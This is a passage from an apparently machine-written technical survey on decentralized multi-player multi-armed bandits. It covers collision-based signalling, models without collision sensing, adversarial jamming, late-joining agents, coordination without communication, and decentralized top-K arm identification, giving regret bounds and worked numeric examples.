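As in DPE2, the leader incurs nearly all the regret from exploring. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) achieves near-optimal group and individual regret with communication of order ln ln T. In its experiments, individual regret was notably lower than with earlier methods.

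Signals matter more if the same arm gives different agents different rewards, as when a radio channel works well in one place and badly in another. The planner then has to find the assignment of agents to arms with the highest total reward. An agent cannot work out its arm in this assignment from its own results, so the agents have to exchange their estimates. The survey describes an algorithm called BEACON, in which agents send only the change in each estimate since the last report. This takes a constant number of rounds on average, whereas sending the whole estimate takes more rounds with each phase. BEACON's regret is of order N²K ln T/Δ up to a logarithm of K, where Δ is now the difference in total reward between the best and second-best assignments. A standard centralized algorithm has the same guarantee.

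### When a zero could mean anything

Many simple devices learn only whether a transmission succeeded, so they cannot tell whether a failure came from a collision or a bad channel. In *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018) studied both this harder model and the one in which agents see their collisions.

Besson and Kaufmann tested a method called Selfish, in which each agent runs UCB on the rewards it receives and ignores the other agents. It did well on average, but in some runs the agents kept colliding and their regret grew in proportion to T.

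Agents can still send signals by repeating them. If the receiver's arm gives a reward of 1 in half of rounds and 0 otherwise, the probability of 17 zeros in a row without a collision is below 1 in 100,000. If the arm gives a reward in only one round in a hundred, it takes 1,146 zeros to get below that probability. In general, sending one bit takes about (ln T)/μ rounds on an arm with average reward μ. The versions of SIC-MMAB for this model therefore require agents to know a lower bound on the worst arm's average reward.

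Huang, Combes and Trinh (2021), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information*, removed this requirement. Their agents first agree on one good arm, whose average is of the same order as the best arm's, and send all signals there. A signal on a better arm needs fewer repetitions, but each collision costs more, and the two effects cancel. The survey gives the communication cost as of order

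KN²·ln T·ln²(1/Δ).

Since communicating a bit reliably now takes about ln T rounds, the regret from communication also grows with ln T. Ignoring constants, the factor in front of ln T is about 1,300 in the example, compared with 24.5 for the planner.

In *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021), agents use collisions as signals even though the reward for colliding need not be zero. Colliding agents receive random rewards whose unknown average is no higher than the worst arm's.

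### An adversary that can jam the signals

If rewards follow no fixed distribution, an adversary can hold an arm at zero indefinitely, so repeating a signal cannot make it reliable. In *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke achieved regret of order √T for two agents that see their collisions, but only T^(3/4) for two that do not. They conjectured that T^(2/3) was the best possible rate without collision information.

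Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, refuted the conjecture with a computer-checked proof. For any number of agents below K, the regret is at most of order

N^(3/2)·√(KT)·ln²(KNT).

The central planner's regret scales as √(NKT), so the agents' regret is N times as large, up to logarithmic factors, but it grows with T and K in the same way.

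The idea is to measure delays by the reward at stake instead of by time. If g arms have positive rewards in some round, agents that spend the round on communication lose at most g. In Gan's scheme, an agent waiting for a message makes progress with probability at least g/(8(N − 1)K). The expected loss before the next piece of information arrives is therefore at most 8(N − 1)K, or 320 in the example, whatever the adversary does. Setting more rewards to zero delays the message but also reduces what the agents could have earned in the meantime.

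The sender encodes the message as random parity checks, each of which is whether a chosen group of bits in the message contains an odd or even number of ones. The sender pulls the receiver's arm to signal one answer and stays away to signal the other. If the receiver gets a positive reward, it knows the sender stayed away. A zero reward could occur with either answer, so the receiver ignores it and waits until it has enough checks to solve for the whole message.

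The agents also need few messages. One of them explores and can change its arm in every round, while the others change theirs only about √(NT/K) times. Multiplying this number by the regret each message adds gives the regret bound. At short horizons the squared logarithm makes the bound useless. In the example, the bound is several million even without the unknown constant, while the agents' total reward can be at most 500,000.

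The adversary must fix all rewards before the game. If it can react to the agents' choices, two agents with three arms and no shared randomness already have regret proportional to T, even if they see their collisions.

### Agents that join late

SIC-MMAB also depends on a common clock, because a collision represents a bit only if both agents know that it is time for a message. Boursier and Perchet consider a common clock unrealistic for radios and describe their own algorithm as "hacking" the model. They therefore propose a second algorithm, DYN-MMAB, for agents that join at unknown times and do not see collisions.

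A new agent plays arms at random. Other agents that are still exploring also choose at random, so collisions with them lower the observed average rewards of all free arms by the same factor and don't change their order. An arm that another agent has already settled on returns only zeros, so the new agent soon avoids it. Once the new agent has identified the best free arm, it tries to settle there.

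The regret is of order NK ln T/Δ² + N²K ln T/μ_N, where Δ here is the smallest gap between neighbouring arms among the N + 1 best. It is still logarithmic in T, but it grows with the square of 1/Δ, and the leading term again includes a factor of N.

*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) also lets agents leave. This adds regret when agents overlook an arm that has become free or waste plays on one that is still occupied. Zhou and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for agents that are active at periodic times.

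### No signals at all

In the strictest model, an agent that collides receives no reward but still sees the reward its arm would have given, so it cannot detect collisions. The agents can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot exchange any information during the game.

The difficulty already appears with two agents, A and B, and three arms. Their estimates differ slightly, so when arms 2 and 3 are almost equal, A may believe the best pair is {1, 2} while B believes it is {1, 3}. To avoid a collision on arm 1, the same agent has to play arm 1 in both cases. By the same argument, arms 2 and 3 each need a fixed player. But one of the two agents would then be responsible for two arms, and it cannot play both when they are the best pair.

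The agents can switch from "A on 1, B on 2" to "A on 2, B on 1" without colliding, but only by passing through zones in which one of them plays arm 3. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, used such zones to obtain regret of order √(T ln T) while almost certainly avoiding collisions. Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the result to any number of agents and arms.

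The agents place the zones at random, using a public source of random numbers such as the weather. The zones must be about as wide as the error ε of the estimates. If the arms in question differ by up to r, the true averages lie in a zone with probability of order ε/r, and each agent then loses at most about r in that round. The expected loss per round is therefore of order ε, whatever r is. After t rounds ε is about √(ln T/t), so the total expected loss over T rounds is of order √(T ln T).

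The full regret bound is of order N·K^(11/2)·√(T ln T), and the probability that the agents ever collide during the game is at most 1/T. With ten arms, even ignoring constants, the bound falls below the trivial limit of NT only after about three trillion rounds.

### No good guarantee for every gap

With signals, agents can achieve regret of order 1/Δ for every gap Δ, ignoring logarithms and factors of N and K. Liu and Sellke (2022) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* that this is impossible without signals.

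The agents could always place the zones where two arms tie for last place among the N best, instead of at random. If the gap Δ between these arms is large, the agents' estimates soon move out of the zone. If it is small, this takes about 1/Δ² rounds, each of which can add a constant amount of regret, so the total regret is of order 1/Δ². Random zones give regret of order √T for every gap, which is better for small gaps and worse for large ones.

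Liu and Sellke describe all the compromises in between. The agents choose thresholds 1 = Δ₀ > Δ₁ > … > 1/√T, and when the gap lies between Δᵢ₊₁ and Δᵢ, their regret is of order 1/(ΔᵢΔᵢ₊₁). For every algorithm, there is a sequence of thresholds for which its regret is at least this large, up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the resulting rates for a million rounds, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of N and K.

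| Strategy | Gap just above 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap just above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold between 1 and 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One threshold, at 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Each threshold half the previous one | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agents that can signal | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Agents that aim for the best possible regret at gaps above 0.1 thus incur regret at ten times the √T rate at smaller gaps. The lower bound holds even if every agent sees a fresh result from every arm in each round, so the extra regret comes from the difficulty of coordinating, not from a lack of data.

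This is compatible with the result that agents who ignore collisions can reach N times the planner's leading term, which concerns a fixed gap Δ as T goes to infinity. According to the survey, the algorithm that achieves this result also has about 1/Δ² rounds in which agents may rank the arms differently and collide. These losses do not grow with T, but when the gap is small they can exceed the leading term until T is very large.

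### Finding the best joint action

*The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (Xu, Nguyen and Chang, 2026) studies agents that send no messages and whose choices combine into a single joint action, such as laboratories that each control one ingredient of a drug combination. If each of N agents has K options, there are Kᴺ joint actions, each with its own average reward. All agents must identify the best few joint actions with a failure probability of at most δ. The paper measures how many rounds this takes, not regret, so its factors are not comparable with those in a regret bound.

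Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over all joint actions, where the gap is an action's distance from the boundary between the best few and the rest. A single learner that sees everything needs at least 2H·ln(1/(2.4δ)) rounds to find the best few with failure probability δ. In one example, two agents with three options each have nine joint actions and look for the best three. H is about 109, so a failure probability of one percent requires more than 800 rounds.

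If all agents see the same reward but not each other's actions, their regret is no higher than a single learner's. They agree on an order of joint actions beforehand and then compute the same averages, so they drop the same actions at the same time.

If the agents see each other's actions but receive separate rewards, their average rewards for each joint action differ. To drop a joint action, an agent deliberately plays a different action when that joint action's turn comes. The other agents see this and drop the joint action too. Each signal takes one round, and the regret bound depends on the number of agents only through a logarithm.

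In the hardest case, agents can't see each other's actions or rewards. They have to follow a fixed schedule through all joint actions, because an agent that skipped one would change what the others were measuring without their knowledge. Xu and colleagues double the width of the confidence intervals so that all agents reach the same answer. Narrowing the doubled intervals back to their original width takes four times as many observations, which gives the fourfold penalty in their bound.

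This penalty is probably unnecessary. If every agent's ordinary intervals contain the true averages, any set that an agent can clearly separate from the rest is the correct one, so the agents agree without wider intervals. The paper's lower bound is also the same in all three cases and has no factor of four. However, the fixed schedule makes agents keep sampling obviously bad actions, which the fourfold figure does not account for. In a simulation with 24 joint actions, the hardest case took about 1.3 million rounds and the other two took between 82,000 and 88,000, a ratio of about 15.

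Agents that send no messages also can't pool their results. When rewards are separate, each round produces N independent results for the same joint action. A learner that combined them would need only about 1/N as many rounds to reach the same certainty as an agent that sees only its own results.

The lower-bound proof by Xu and colleagues counts only an agent's own rewards as evidence, much like the old proofs for collisions, so it does not establish their claim that pooling is impossible for any agents that cannot communicate. If agents see each other's actions, one agent's deviation from a fixed schedule can carry information to the others about what it has measured. Xu and colleagues leave open whether such deviations could recover the N-fold gain. Even when actions are hidden, a deviation changes the rewards that the other agents receive, so the N-fold loss is certain only for agents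 that keep to a fixed schedule.
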